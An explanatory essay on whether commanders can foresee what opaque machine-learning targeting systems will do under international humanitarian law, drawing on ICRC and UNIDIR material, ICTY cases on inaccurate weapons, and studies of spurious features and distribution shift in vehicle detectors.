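# Black-box AI and foreseeability in humanitarian law: can commanders predict what a learning targeting system will do?

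## What is a black-box targeting system, and where does it enter an attack?

A black-box targeting system is software, or a weapon containing software, that helps armed forces find, identify or strike targets, but whose path from input to output people cannot follow. They can see the input, such as drone video, and the output, such as a box around a vehicle labeled "military truck", but neither the maker nor the user can fully explain how the calculations in between led to that result. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a program learns how to do a task from examples rather than from written instructions.

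This opacity matters because the lawfulness of an attack under international humanitarian law, the rules on how parties to an armed conflict may fight, depends largely on what the commander could expect beforehand, not just on the results. "Commander" here means anyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack and so bears the legal duties of care that go with it. An effect is foreseeable if a reasonable commander could expect it from the information reasonably available before the attack. A commander who relies on a black-box system therefore has to form expectations about a process that nobody can explain. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting this law, warned in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) that commanders will find it difficult to meet their obligations if they cannot foresee the consequences of activating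 an autonomous weapon.

The three most important rules are distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction requires commanders to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the commander anticipates. Precautions are practical steps to protect civilians in a particular attack, such as checking that the target is what it appears to be, choosing a weapon and a time that reduce the harm, and calling off the strike if the facts change. All three rules leave room for judgement. Vestner (2025) argues in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* that AI will make some of their looser elements more objective, but this assumes that commanders can rely on the software's output.

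In a hypothetical case, a drone flies along a road some way behind the enemy's front line. Army trucks carry ammunition on the road, which farmers, bus drivers and aid convoys also use. The drone's camera feeds a detector, a machine-learning model trained to mark military trucks.

### How a model learns to mark a truck

Older targeting software follows written rules. In many air-defence systems, as the ICRC describes them, sensors detect an incoming object and the program fires if the object's speed and path fall within set limits. Anyone with the source code can read that rule and work out what the program will do with a given input. An incoming rocket is easy to describe this way, but a military truck is much harder. A rule that required six wheels, green paint and a canvas cover would miss a truck under netting and pick out many timber lorries.

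So the engineers collect pictures instead. People go through thousands of images and label each vehicle as a military truck or as something else. To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each point. The engineers pass these numbers through a neural network, which consists of layers of small arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁, x₂ and so on by weights w₁, w₂ and so on, adds up the products together with a constant b, and applies a simple function f to the sum:

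output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result goes to units in the next layer, and the last layer produces the network's answer. The weights and constants are the model's parameters. At first they are more or less random, and so are the answers. To train the network, a program runs a labelled image through it, measures how far the answer is from the label, and changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with more images until the answers match the labels most of the time. In Scientific American, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared such a network to a box with millions of knobs that are adjusted during training until the box gives the right answers for its examples.

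Training produces a set of numbers. No single number means "canvas cover" or "six wheels", and no line of code defines a truck. The main difference from a written rule is that the engineers chose the examples and the learning method, but not what the model would learn from them. The ICRC gives the example of a model trained only on pictures of cats on chairs. It may later recognise cats only when they sit on chairs, or it may label an empty chair as a cat. The truck detector could similarly have learned to rely on the checkpoint that stood beside the army trucks in its training pictures.

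Some researchers dislike the phrase "black box" because it suggests concealment. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nothing in such systems is hidden, since one can look at every number they compute, and he preferred to call them "a complex box" (testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca). He is right about an engineer who has the model on a workstation. An officer who uses a company's product may also face secrecy, but the system would be just as complex without it. Some learned models are easier to read than others. Some store what they have learned in an organised structure that a user can query, at least while it is small, but the neural networks that dominate image recognition do not.

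The detector gives each vehicle a score, say between 0 and 1, and the engineers or operators set a threshold above which it draws a box. A civilian lorry inside a box is a false positive, and a military truck without one is a false negative. The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that the system wrongly marks as targets. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 will usually leave fewer civilian lorries in boxes but miss more military trucks, and no setting removes both errors if the detector cannot fully separate the two kinds of vehicle. Only a comparison with known cases can establish how often vehicles that score 0.9 really are military trucks, and the share need not be nine in ten.

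Learning from labelled examples, as here, is called supervised learning. In unsupervised learning, the program sorts unlabelled data into groups it finds itself, which could reveal unusual patterns of movement on the road. In reinforcement learning, it works towards a goal by trial and error, usually in a simulation. The ICRC associates reinforcement learning more with strategy and decision-making than with recognising images.

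### From finding the truck to counting the damage

Armed forces plan attacks in broadly similar stages, though the names vary: they find a possible target, identify it, verify the identification, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon, strike, and assess the result. A model can be used at every stage. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) describes AI as already part of everyday armed conflict, in surveillance and intelligence as well as targeting.

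On the road, finding means noticing something worth a look. A drone can record far more video than analysts can watch, so the detector is first used to reduce hours of footage to a few dozen boxes. Its omissions are hard to notice at this stage because nobody examines the footage it didn't flag. Identification is the detector's central task, and it bears directly on distinction because a box labeled "military truck" is a claim that the vehicle is a lawful target.

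Verification ought to be an independent check. An analyst might compare the picture with intercepted radio traffic, or ask whether the army has handed the truck over to a hospital. Software can help by showing several sources on one screen. It helps much less if the second source is another model working from the same video, because whatever misled the first model may well mislead the second, and their agreement would then look like confirmation.

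The next step is to estimate the harm, on which proportionality depends. Somebody has to judge how many people are near the truck and what a given warhead would do to them. According to *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US Air Force uses a targeting application with optional AI tools that scan data for signs of civilians or civilian infrastructure at risk. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) lists more detailed proportionality assessments among the ways AI could improve compliance with the law. This is plausible, because such tools can search material that a human team would have no time to read. But if a model overlooks the market beside the road, its estimate will be too low, and a commander who relies on it will expect too little harm.

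Software may then recommend a munition and a time of attack, such as when the truck will be furthest from the houses. During the strike, a model may guide the weapon or, in some designs, make the final choice of target. Afterwards, another model may compare images from before and after the strike and classify the truck as destroyed. If nobody visits the site, a mistaken identification can go unnoticed even after this assessment, and engineers may later use it as a labelled example to train the detector.

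These stages feed one another. A wrong box at the second stage distorts the harm estimate and the choice of weapon, and the recommendation the commander sees may combine the output of four or five models. William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether anyone could explain the combined output of such linked systems, even if each made sense on its own. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, urge states to examine the whole assembly of sensors, algorithms and control interfaces, because hidden interactions between the parts can produce effects that examining the AI component alone would miss.

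### Systems that recommend and systems that attack

A decision-support system recommends targets or estimates harm while a person decides on the attack. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, which is still fairly unusual. Dorsey and Bo (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that most of the debate has been about autonomous weapons, with comparatively little about decision support.

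The truck detector can belong to either kind. If it draws a box around a vehicle on a screen, an operator looks at the vehicle, and the commander orders a strike on it, the detector is decision support. If it is built into a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, and the drone dives at the first vehicle that scores above the threshold, it is part of an autonomous weapon. The commander who launches the drone has approved a target profile, a general description of what the weapon should attack. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the ICRC stresses that the user of such a weapon does not choose or even know the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

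With decision support, the commander must foresee the effect of one strike on one vehicle, and the operator has a picture to look at, though they may just accept the box without looking. With the loitering munition, the commander must foresee the effect of any strike the weapon might carry out along that road during its flight, including strikes on vehicles that had not yet set out at launch. The legal duties fall on people in both cases. The ICRC's position is that the humans who use an autonomous weapon must comply with the law, and that the weapon cannot do so for them.

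A targeting system's autonomy and its opacity can vary separately. The record up to 2019 suggests that autonomous weapons were, if anything, less opaque than decision-support systems. The ICRC cited a count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute of 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting. By the ICRC's definition, 49 of them were autonomous weapons, and another 50 recognised targets automatically to advise a human operator. The autonomous weapons then in service generally followed simple written rules and attacked targets such as missiles and radars, while armed forces were starting to use neural networks for image recognition to help analysts. That inventory is now old, and the ICRC itself noted that a software upgrade could be enough to turn a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one.

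Systems also differ in whether they go on learning during use. In most civilian applications, according to the same ICRC report, training stops before use, because combining the two leads to more errors. A detector trained this way keeps the parameters it had when engineers tested it. It may still behave unexpectedly when it meets things the tests did not include, but the tests were at least of the same model. A system that continues to learn in use changes its parameters as new data arrive, so the test results describe it only to the extent that its behaviour has not changed. The ICRC's example of what can go wrong is a chatbot that soon began expressing extremist views. In a common middle case, the model does not learn during a mission, but engineers retrain it between missions on the footage it has brought back. It is then uncertain how well the earlier tests apply to each new version.

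### Predictability and understandability

People who argue about these systems often use "predictability" and "understandability" as if they meant the same thing. Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes them. Put simply, Holland Michel writes, an AI system should do what people expect of it, for reasons they can make sense of. Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a system will do in given conditions, and understandability is how well they can grasp how and why it produces its outputs. UNIDIR's announcement of the study, *Mystery Machines* (2020), acknowledged that the meaning of both words for intelligent systems was still far from clear.

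People can understand how a system works without being able to predict its effects, and vice versa. The ICRC's example of a system that is understood but unpredictable is the anti-personnel landmine. Anyone can understand that a weight above a certain limit sets it off, but whoever lays it cannot know who will step on it, or when. The indiscriminate effects of this led to the treaty ban of 1997. Anti-radar loitering weapons have a milder form of the same problem. Their user knows that they attack only a specific type of radar signal, but not which radar they will hit or who will be next to it.

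For the opposite case, suppose testers fly the truck detector over one stretch of the road for a month, in steady weather and ordinary traffic, and it marks 97 of every 100 military trucks and wrongly marks one civilian vehicle in 200. If the next month is similar, they can predict quite accurately how many mistakes it will make, although none of them can say which features of a vehicle make the detector mark it. A comparison the ICRC made for reinforcement learning also fits here: rain that falls on an unknown mountain will end up in the lake below, but nobody can predict its route.

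Confusingly, the ICRC uses "predictability" in two senses. The broad sense is knowing the outcome of activating a weapon. The narrow sense is knowing the process by which the weapon works, which is close to what UNIDIR calls understandability. Reliability is a separate measure of how often a system fails, so a landmine that detonates every time is very reliable.

Spazian and colleagues, summarising the 2020 study, stress that both qualities depend on the user's capacity to understand the system and on the environment, as well as on the machine, and that neither is fixed or universally measurable. The engineer who trained the truck detector can anticipate mistakes that would surprise a newly posted operator. The same model may be quite predictable on a desert supply route and much less so on a city ring road. Anyone who calls a system predictable should therefore be able to say for whom, where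 and for how long.

Commentators disagree about whether predictability is enough without understanding. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for human control over weapons, holds that users need a sufficient understanding of a system because without it they also lose predictability. Boothby asks whether a system might have passed its tests by reaching right answers for the wrong reasons, which could later lead it to a disastrous answer. The month of good results on the road cannot rule this out. If the detector has been responding to the checkpoint, its good results will last only until the checkpoint moves or a bus stops beside it.

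## What does humanitarian law require a commander to foresee?

In humanitarian law, the duty to foresee comes from several rules on attacks, not from a single rule called a "foreseeability requirement". Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, point out that many concepts in this law depend on some notion of foreseeability, so they expect uninterpretable software to make the duties harder to fulfil. However, the rules do not all require the same kind of foresight. A commander may know that the truck detector wrongly marks one civilian vehicle in 200 and still not know whether it has wrongly marked the vehicle on the screen.

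### The wording of the rules

Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, those liable to strike military objectives and civilians alike. Subparagraph (a) covers attacks not directed at a specific military objective, such as shelling a whole district because there are soldiers somewhere in it. Subparagraph (b) covers attacks using a weapon or method that "cannot be directed" at such an objective, and (c) covers those using one whose effects "cannot be limited" as the Protocol requires. A commander can satisfy (a) by picking a proper target, but to satisfy (b) and (c) must also know beforehand how the weapon performs.

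"Cannot be directed" must be a matter of degree, since every weapon misses sometimes, and the Protocol gives no figure for how often or how far is too much. "Cannot be limited" is vaguer. According to the ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, a commentary in its study of customary law, the phrase leaves open what the limits are, but state practice suggests it covers weapons whose effects cannot be controlled in time and space. A US Air Force pamphlet gives the example of biological weapons. An army can aim germs at a barracks but cannot keep the infection from spreading beyond it. A loitering munition might come close to this if it kept attacking trucks on a road after the army had left and only farmers were using it.

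A separate rule bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, and a state's legal review under article 36 should catch these before anyone uses them. A weapon can pass that review and still be unsuitable for a particular area. In its position paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC describes a commander activating one against troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The ICRC regards this as an indiscriminate attack, even if the weapon would be lawful elsewhere.

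Article 51(5)(b), which contains the rule of proportionality, treats a disproportionate attack as a kind of indiscriminate attack. It requires the commander to compare two predictions, the harm that "may be expected" and the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Because commanders apply the rule before and during an attack, Boogaard, in *Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, gives the actual outcome only a limited role in judging them. A strike can therefore be unlawful even if it kills no civilians, or lawful even if it kills a family. The ICRC, reporting on an expert meeting on proportionality, calls incidental harm to civilians lawful, though regrettable, only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive.

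In the ICRC's view, a commander must consider all reasonably foreseeable harm that the attack would cause, direct or indirect, with no limit of time or distance. If the target is a truck carrying ammunition, the commander has to consider a second explosion, and perhaps the villages that will lose their water if the blast breaks a pipe under the road. The military advantage the commander may count is narrower, because it must be "concrete and direct", which excludes speculative or remote benefits.

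Incidental harm means harm to civilians from an attack on a lawful target. If the detector marks a farmer's lorry and a drone destroys it, the farmer's death is not incidental in this sense, because the lorry was the target. This sort of mistake falls mainly under the duty of verification in article 57(2)(a). That provision contains three duties for those who plan or decide upon an attack:

- (i) do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
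- (ii) take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it;
- (iii) refrain from any attack that may be expected to cause excessive harm.

"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. States wrote this definition into later treaties on mines and incendiary weapons. An officer under fire may therefore check less than one with more time. But the ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot justify leaving out a precaution that another available weapon would have allowed. The duty in (ii) therefore requires comparing options. If a drone crew could practicably watch the truck for ten minutes before firing, the commander has to estimate the likely results of that option as well as those of using the loitering munition.

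Commanders must base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them from all sources, and the ICRC adds that they must do everything feasible to obtain enough information for a meaningful assessment. An officer who could easily have asked the engineers which roads they had tested the detector on, but did not, can hardly plead ignorance.

Under article 57(2)(b), commanders must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm may be excessive. The duty to look ahead therefore continues until the weapon strikes, and the ICRC concludes that instructions issued in advance are not enough on their own. If the detector only advises, its operator may still see the truck turn in at a hospital gate. But if nobody is watching a loitering munition's video, such a change cannot become apparent to anyone, and the duty to cancel has no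 practical effect.

The ICRC (2020) describes the duty to attack only military objectives as "absolute and not subject to feasibility". What is feasible determines only how much checking a commander must do. If doubt remains after the checks, the Protocol requires the commander to presume that a person is a civilian and that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not in military use. Armies sometimes requisition civilian lorries, and the ICRC notes that such a vehicle is a lawful target only while the army is using it. A detector could therefore identify the type of vehicle correctly and still be wrong about its legal status.

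### States outside the Protocol

The United States and India have not joined Additional Protocol I, but they are still subject to customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states generally do and accept as binding. The drafting conference voted 77 to 1 in favour of article 51, with 16 abstentions. France voted against it, fearing that the complexity of paragraph 4 would hamper defence against an invader, but entered no reservation to the article when it later ratified the Protocol.

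The ICRC concludes that the definition of indiscriminate attacks is customary law in both wars between states and civil wars, citing American and Indian practice and reporting no official practice to the contrary. *Proportionality in Attack* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) reaches the same conclusion about proportionality. The ICRC's study also lists the precautions as custom, with small differences from the Protocol. For example, the Protocol requires that an attack be cancelled if it turns out to be unlawful, while the customary rule requires commanders to do everything feasible to cancel it. These formulations are the ICRC's reading of state practice, and governments may dispute details. Still, an American commander could not justify relying blindly on the truck detector by pointing out that the United States never ratified the Protocol.

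### Judging a commander without hindsight

The classic case on judging commanders by what they could know at the time is that of Lothar Rendulic, a German general. His army devastated Finnmark, in the far north of Norway, as it retreated in late 1944, burning towns and forcing the inhabitants to leave. After the war, a US military tribunal at Nuremberg tried him and other generals in the Hostage Case. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949) records the Finnmark charge as wanton destruction of private and public property. Rendulic pleaded military necessity, because he had expected Soviet troops to pursue him.

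The tribunal acquitted Rendulic on this charge in February 1948. Fergus Murray Sculpture's *The Acquittal of Rendulic for the destruction of Finnmark*, a page on a personal website, reproduces the tribunal's conclusion that he "may have erred in the exercise of his judgment" but had committed no crime, since he could honestly conclude that the situation required the destruction. The judges sentenced him to 20 years in prison on other charges, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. Lawyers drew the Rendulic Rule from the acquittal, which is that commanders should be judged on the situation as it appeared to them, not on what became known later.

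An officer may sincerely trust the truck detector because a colleague praised it. If "honestly" requires only sincerity, the law requires very little foresight. According to the Asser Institute's description, the volume *Honest Errors?* rejects this reading. It uses newly discovered documents to cast doubt on whether Rendulic really thought the destruction necessary, and argues that, despite some ambiguity in the judgment, a commander's belief must also be objectively reasonable. One chapter, *The Inclusion of Finnmark's Devastation and Forced Evacuation Charge in Hostage*, argues that the tribunal that tried Rendulic did not consider all the available information. About 500 days earlier, the International Military Tribunal had convicted his superior, Alfred Jodl, on the same facts.

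Later judges confirmed that the test includes reasonableness. In December 2003, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) gave its trial judgment on Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo from September 1992 to August 1994 and was accused of a campaign of sniping and shelling against the city's civilians. In the extracts in the ICRC's *A. Trial Chamber, Judgement and Opinion*, the judges treat an attack as disproportionate if a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, who used the available information sensibly, could have foreseen excessive harm to civilians. They apply a similar test to individual targets, prohibiting an attack on a person when it is not reasonable, on the information available, to believe that the person is a combatant.

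A commander is judged against an imaginary person in the same position, under the same time pressure and without intelligence that arrived the next day. This person is reasonably well informed and uses the information sensibly, so a test report that lists the detector's known mistakes counts against a commander who left it unread. Because what a well-informed officer knows changes over time, a mistake that would have surprised everyone when armies first tried such detectors becomes foreseeable once reports of similar mistakes have circulated.

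The Galić judges held that a conviction requires at least recklessness and that negligence is not enough. An unreasonable attack can therefore violate humanitarian law even if the commander lacked the mental state required for a war crime.

### Weapons that miss

Two ICTY cases from the war in Croatia dealt with inaccurate weapons, and they come closest to a judicial view of how much uncertainty is acceptable. In one, Milan Martić, president of the Republic of Serbian Krajina, a breakaway Serb territory in Croatia, ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb that killed seven people and injured 214 on 2 and 3 May 1995. The ICRC's *A. Rule 61 Decision* contains extracts from the proceedings.

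The weapon was the M-87 Orkan, an unguided rocket. Each rocket carried 288 bomblets and released them 800 to 1,000 metres above the ground. Each bomblet threw out 420 pellets that could kill at ten metres. Martić's lawyers argued that there were military targets in Zagreb, and his army had reported firing at the Ministry of Defence, the Presidential Palace and the airport. The rockets hit only one of these, the airport, where one bomblet landed in a parking lot.

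The trial judges considered it irrelevant whether there were military targets. The crews had fired from between 47 and 51 kilometres away, at the limit of the rocket's range, where its error is about 1,000 metres in any direction. The bomblets from one rocket cover about two hectares. A circle of that radius covers about 314 hectares, so if the rockets were equally likely to land anywhere in it, each would have had less than one chance in 100 of covering a given spot. The judges concluded in 2007 that the Orkan, given its characteristics and the firing range, was "incapable of hitting specific targets". The appeal judges upheld this in 2008.

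The judges reached this conclusion without requiring that anyone knew where a given rocket would fall. They relied on the spread of the rockets, which was known to those involved, and on the density of the city. They considered that the effects were known beyond doubt after the first day, when news reports had shown the damage. The harm to civilians was predictable, and this counted against Martić. Predicting a weapon's effects accurately does not help a commander if those effects are unlawful.

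In August 1995, the Croatian army under General Ante Gotovina shelled Knin and three other towns in the Krajina. There was no agreed figure for the guns' accuracy, so the trial judges made their own rule, which was discussed on appeal in a passage Voudouri reproduces in *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*. If a shell landed within 200 metres of a legitimate target, they accepted that the gunners had aimed at the target. They counted shells that landed farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. Under this rule, many shells counted against Gotovina. According to the SENSE Center, about 40 fell near the headquarters of the European monitoring mission, 300 metres from the nearest military target, and four fell beside Knin hospital, 450 metres from a military target. The trial judges sentenced him to 24 years in prison.

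The witnesses had given very different figures for accuracy:

| Witness | Estimated error | Limits of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Konings | 18 to 60 metres | 155-millimetre guns at 14.5 kilometres; some Croatian guns were 3.5 to 12.5 kilometres farther away |
| Rajčić | 70 to 75 metres | 130-millimetre guns; he apparently did not allow for wind speed or air temperature |
| Leslie | 400 metres | Also made no explicit allowance for such conditions; the only figure for the less precise BM-21 rocket launchers |

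None of them had suggested 200 metres. In 2012 the appeal judges found that the trial judges had never explained where the number came from. They also noted that the trial judges had rejected Leslie's 400 metres partly because it ignored wind and temperature, but had not allowed for these either. The prosecutors defended the 200 metres as a generous margin that favoured the accused. Gotovina's lawyers replied that only 13 impacts would have fallen outside a 400-metre margin.

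A majority of the appeal judges also held that even the most distant impacts did not prove unlawful shelling, partly because the gunners might have been firing at moving military vehicles. Gotovina went free. Judge Agius dissented and found the majority's reasoning contradictory. He asked how guns accurate enough to hit a moving police car could miss fixed targets with known coordinates by hundreds of metres. His objection is strong, although a single hit on a car is weak evidence of accuracy.

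The trial judges had also found the shelling of Martić's apartment in Knin disproportionate because of the risk to civilians. The appeal judges objected that Martić was a lawful target, that nobody had made a concrete assessment of the military advantage, and that the trial judges had made no findings on the resulting damage or casualties. The last objection is awkward because the rule concerns expected harm. Actual casualties can be evidence of what a commander should have expected, but an attack can break the rule without causing any.

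The appeal judges did not replace the 200 metres with another distance. A commander therefore cannot rely on a general legal tolerance for error, whether in metres or in misidentified vehicles. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that outsiders also have little access to the military information they would need to assess such decisions independently. In Gotovina, the error figures had to come from a few witnesses, and the best figures were for a different gun at a shorter range. Anyone applying the reasoning to the truck detector would need its error rate on that road, or on one much like it.

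### One strike, many strikes or the mechanism

People who ask whether a weapon is foreseeable can mean three things. The first is the result of one engagement, such as whether this strike will destroy an army truck and nothing else. The second is the error rate over many engagements, such as one civilian vehicle in 200. The third is the mechanism, the reason the detector marks one vehicle and ignores another. The Protocol does not use these categories, so sorting its rules into them takes some interpretation.

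| Provision | One engagement | Rate of error over many | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51(4)(b): "cannot be directed" | The exact result need not be known | Central: accuracy in the conditions of the attack | Useful for judging where that accuracy holds |
| 51(4)(c): "cannot be limited" | The outer limits of the effects | Of little help if the worst case is rare | Often needed to know what stops the effects |
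| 51(5)(b): proportionality | The expected harm and advantage of this attack | The usual basis for both estimates | Not mentioned |
| 57(2)(a)(i): verification | The status of this target | Indicates how far to trust the source | Not mentioned |
| 57(2)(a)(ii): choice of weapon | A comparison of the likely results | Needed for each available weapon | Useful if the weapons fail in different ways |
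| 57(2)(b): cancellation | The status of this target until the strike | Of little help | Useful for spotting a failure in progress |

Several of the rules apply to each particular attack, so a system's good average performance cannot excuse a strike on a vehicle that the commander had reason to think was a school bus. It therefore matters what counts as one attack. The ICRC treats each occasion on which an autonomous weapon selects and engages something as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. On this view, the commander must be satisfied beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes in the circumstances. Others might treat the weapon's whole flight as one attack. Britain, France, the United States and several other states hold that commanders should assess military advantage for an attack as a whole, but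 the ICRC replies that even such an attack must be a finite event with defined limits.

The error rate still matters, because it is often the only evidence about a strike that has not yet happened. To forecast errors from it, a commander also needs to know the mix of traffic. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles use the road in a day and 200 of them are military trucks. At the rates from its month of tests, the detector will mark about 194 of the trucks (97 in 100) and 4 of the 800 civilian vehicles (one in 200), so about one in 50 of the vehicles it marks will be civilian. If the army then moves most of its convoys to another road, and only 20 of the 1,000 vehicles are military trucks, the detector will mark about 19 trucks and 5 civilian vehicles. About one in five of the marked vehicles will now be civilian, although the detector has not changed. A commander could foresee this only by knowing about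 the convoys as well as the test results.

Defenders of learning targeting systems can fairly point out that older weapons are uncertain too. A gunner cannot say exactly where the next shell will land, but shells scatter around the aim point over a distance that grows with range, so the commander can check on a map which houses lie within it. Each shell also scatters independently, so errors largely average out over many shots.

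A homing munition usually hits the object whose signal it follows, but if it loses that signal or picks up another, it may hit something far from the intended target. The ICRC compares these munitions with autonomous weapons. To judge whether an attack with a guided munition is lawful, the user has to know whether it follows GPS or a laser, because enemy jamming can defeat GPS guidance and smoke can defeat laser guidance. The user needs to know what the munition responds to and what can mislead it, but not how its electronics work.

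Like the homing munition's mistakes, the truck detector's do not cluster around an aim point. They fall on whatever vehicles resemble a military truck to it, and they may well repeat. An error rate of one in 200 might be spread over all civilian traffic, or it might come from the same five green timber lorries being marked every time they pass. In the second case the monthly rate is still accurate, but the risk to most drivers is close to zero and the risk to the timber drivers is very high. Once the operators have noticed the pattern, a reasonable commander would have to expect more mistakes of this kind and check any vehicle that could be a timber lorry.

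No provision in the table mentions how a weapon works, and the judges in Martić needed the rocket's range and spread, not its design. Some lawyers nevertheless think the rules imply more. Kwik and Van Engers conclude that the use of fully opaque AI could violate the law. The ICRC regards the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain as "tantamount to blind firing". Even under the more modest standard for homing munitions, a commander should be able to name the signal the weapon responds to. The truck detector might be responding to the canvas cover, the six wheels or the checkpoint in the background, and its engineers cannot tell which.

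## Why is a trained model's behaviour hard to predict?

The truck detector is opaque, so its engineers cannot tell whether it responds to trucks or to the checkpoint beside them. Opacity explains some of the surprises a detector can cause, but fewer than people often assume. We can see how many by asking which surprises would remain if the engineers had a complete, readable description of everything the detector responds to.

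Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give two reasons why no such description exists. A network may be opaque in practice, because it has too many parameters and connections for anyone to work through. It may also be opaque in principle, because people cannot interpret its layers. They think virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. A user who does not know what could cause a mistake also does not know which limits on use would prevent it.

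### Accidental clues

A spurious feature is something that goes with the right answer in the training data only by accident, like the checkpoint. Radar provides a well-documented military example. Since the late 1990s, researchers have tested vehicle recognition on MSTAR, a public American set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, and networks now name the type correctly about 99% of the time. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every image, removing the vehicle and leaving only a thin frame of ground, and trained a network on these frames. It still named the missing vehicle correctly in 73.3% of the test images, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground must differ somehow between vehicle types, but the details of the collection that might explain this are not public.

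This shows that the clue exists, but not that a network trained on whole images relies on it. An older experiment that Shaya cites is better evidence of such reliance. When researchers removed the background from the test images, the accuracy of a classifier trained on whole images fell from 98% to 33%, though some of that drop may have occurred because the training set contained no blanked images. Specialists have known about the problem since 2004, and *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) still lists it as a common pitfall of MSTAR. Shaya found the same clue in ATRNet-STAR, a newer and much larger set with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. With the vehicle removed, a network identified its type correctly 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

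A readable description of what the network had learned would prevent most surprises of this kind. The engineers would see that it relied on the checkpoint, and could add training pictures of checkpoints without trucks or warn the users. They can also look for the fault without access to the network's workings, as Shaya did, by hiding the vehicle and seeing how the score changes. But this works only if they think of hiding the right thing.

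### Snow, new roads and new vehicles

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and tested and the conditions in which it is used. The truck detector passed its month of tests in steady weather. In January, snow covers the canvas tops. The air force fits a camera with a different resolution, and the enemy, having lost many trucks, begins to move ammunition in bakery vans. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how performance can drop quickly outside the training data, even after changes that a person would expect not to matter.

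Shaya measured such a drop with the civilian vehicles. The network was trained on radar images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested on images of vehicles at a factory, in a town and in woodland. Accuracy was 96.8% on fresh images from the training scenes and 22.8% in the new ones. A network trained and tested on the vehicles alone reached 30.8% in the new scenes, so the background that had helped in the training scenes was misleading in the new ones. But 30.8% is still poor, so most of the drop must have some other cause.

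Losses on ordinary aerial photographs can be smaller, though still serious. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) trained four detectors to find small vehicles around Selwyn in New Zealand and tested them on photographs of Utah at the same resolution. Detectors trained in Utah scored at least 25.7% higher on the Utah test than the same designs trained in New Zealand. Training on artificial pictures of Utah recovered part of the loss, raising one detector's score from 62.9 to 75.4 out of 100. But to make these pictures, the team needed real photographs of Utah, each labelled to show whether it contained a vehicle. An army could do the same only if it knew early enough where it would fight.

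In the broadest comparison, *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 detectors on images from Italy to find replicas or inert examples of two types of landmine lying on the ground. They then tested the detectors on 3,743 other Italian images and 4,436 from the United States. The overall score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of mines a detector finds with the share of its marks that are right. For the other two columns, the team set each detector's threshold on Italian images and kept it fixed.

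| Detector | Overall score, Italy → US | Marks that were right, Italy → US | Mines found, Italy → US |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-S | 0.908 → 0.470 | 91.8% → 45.9% | 84.7% → 39.7% |
| YOLO26-N | 0.874 → 0.235 | 91.2% → 49.5% | 78.5% → 19.4% |
| D-FINE-XL | 0.779 → 0.449 | 91.1% → 97.8% | 76.4% → 36.1% |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 0.851 → 0.723 | 92.5% → 78.5% | 75.0% → 59.9% |
| RF-DETR-L | 0.880 → 0.799 | 93.2% → 88.3% | 80.5% → 67.5% |

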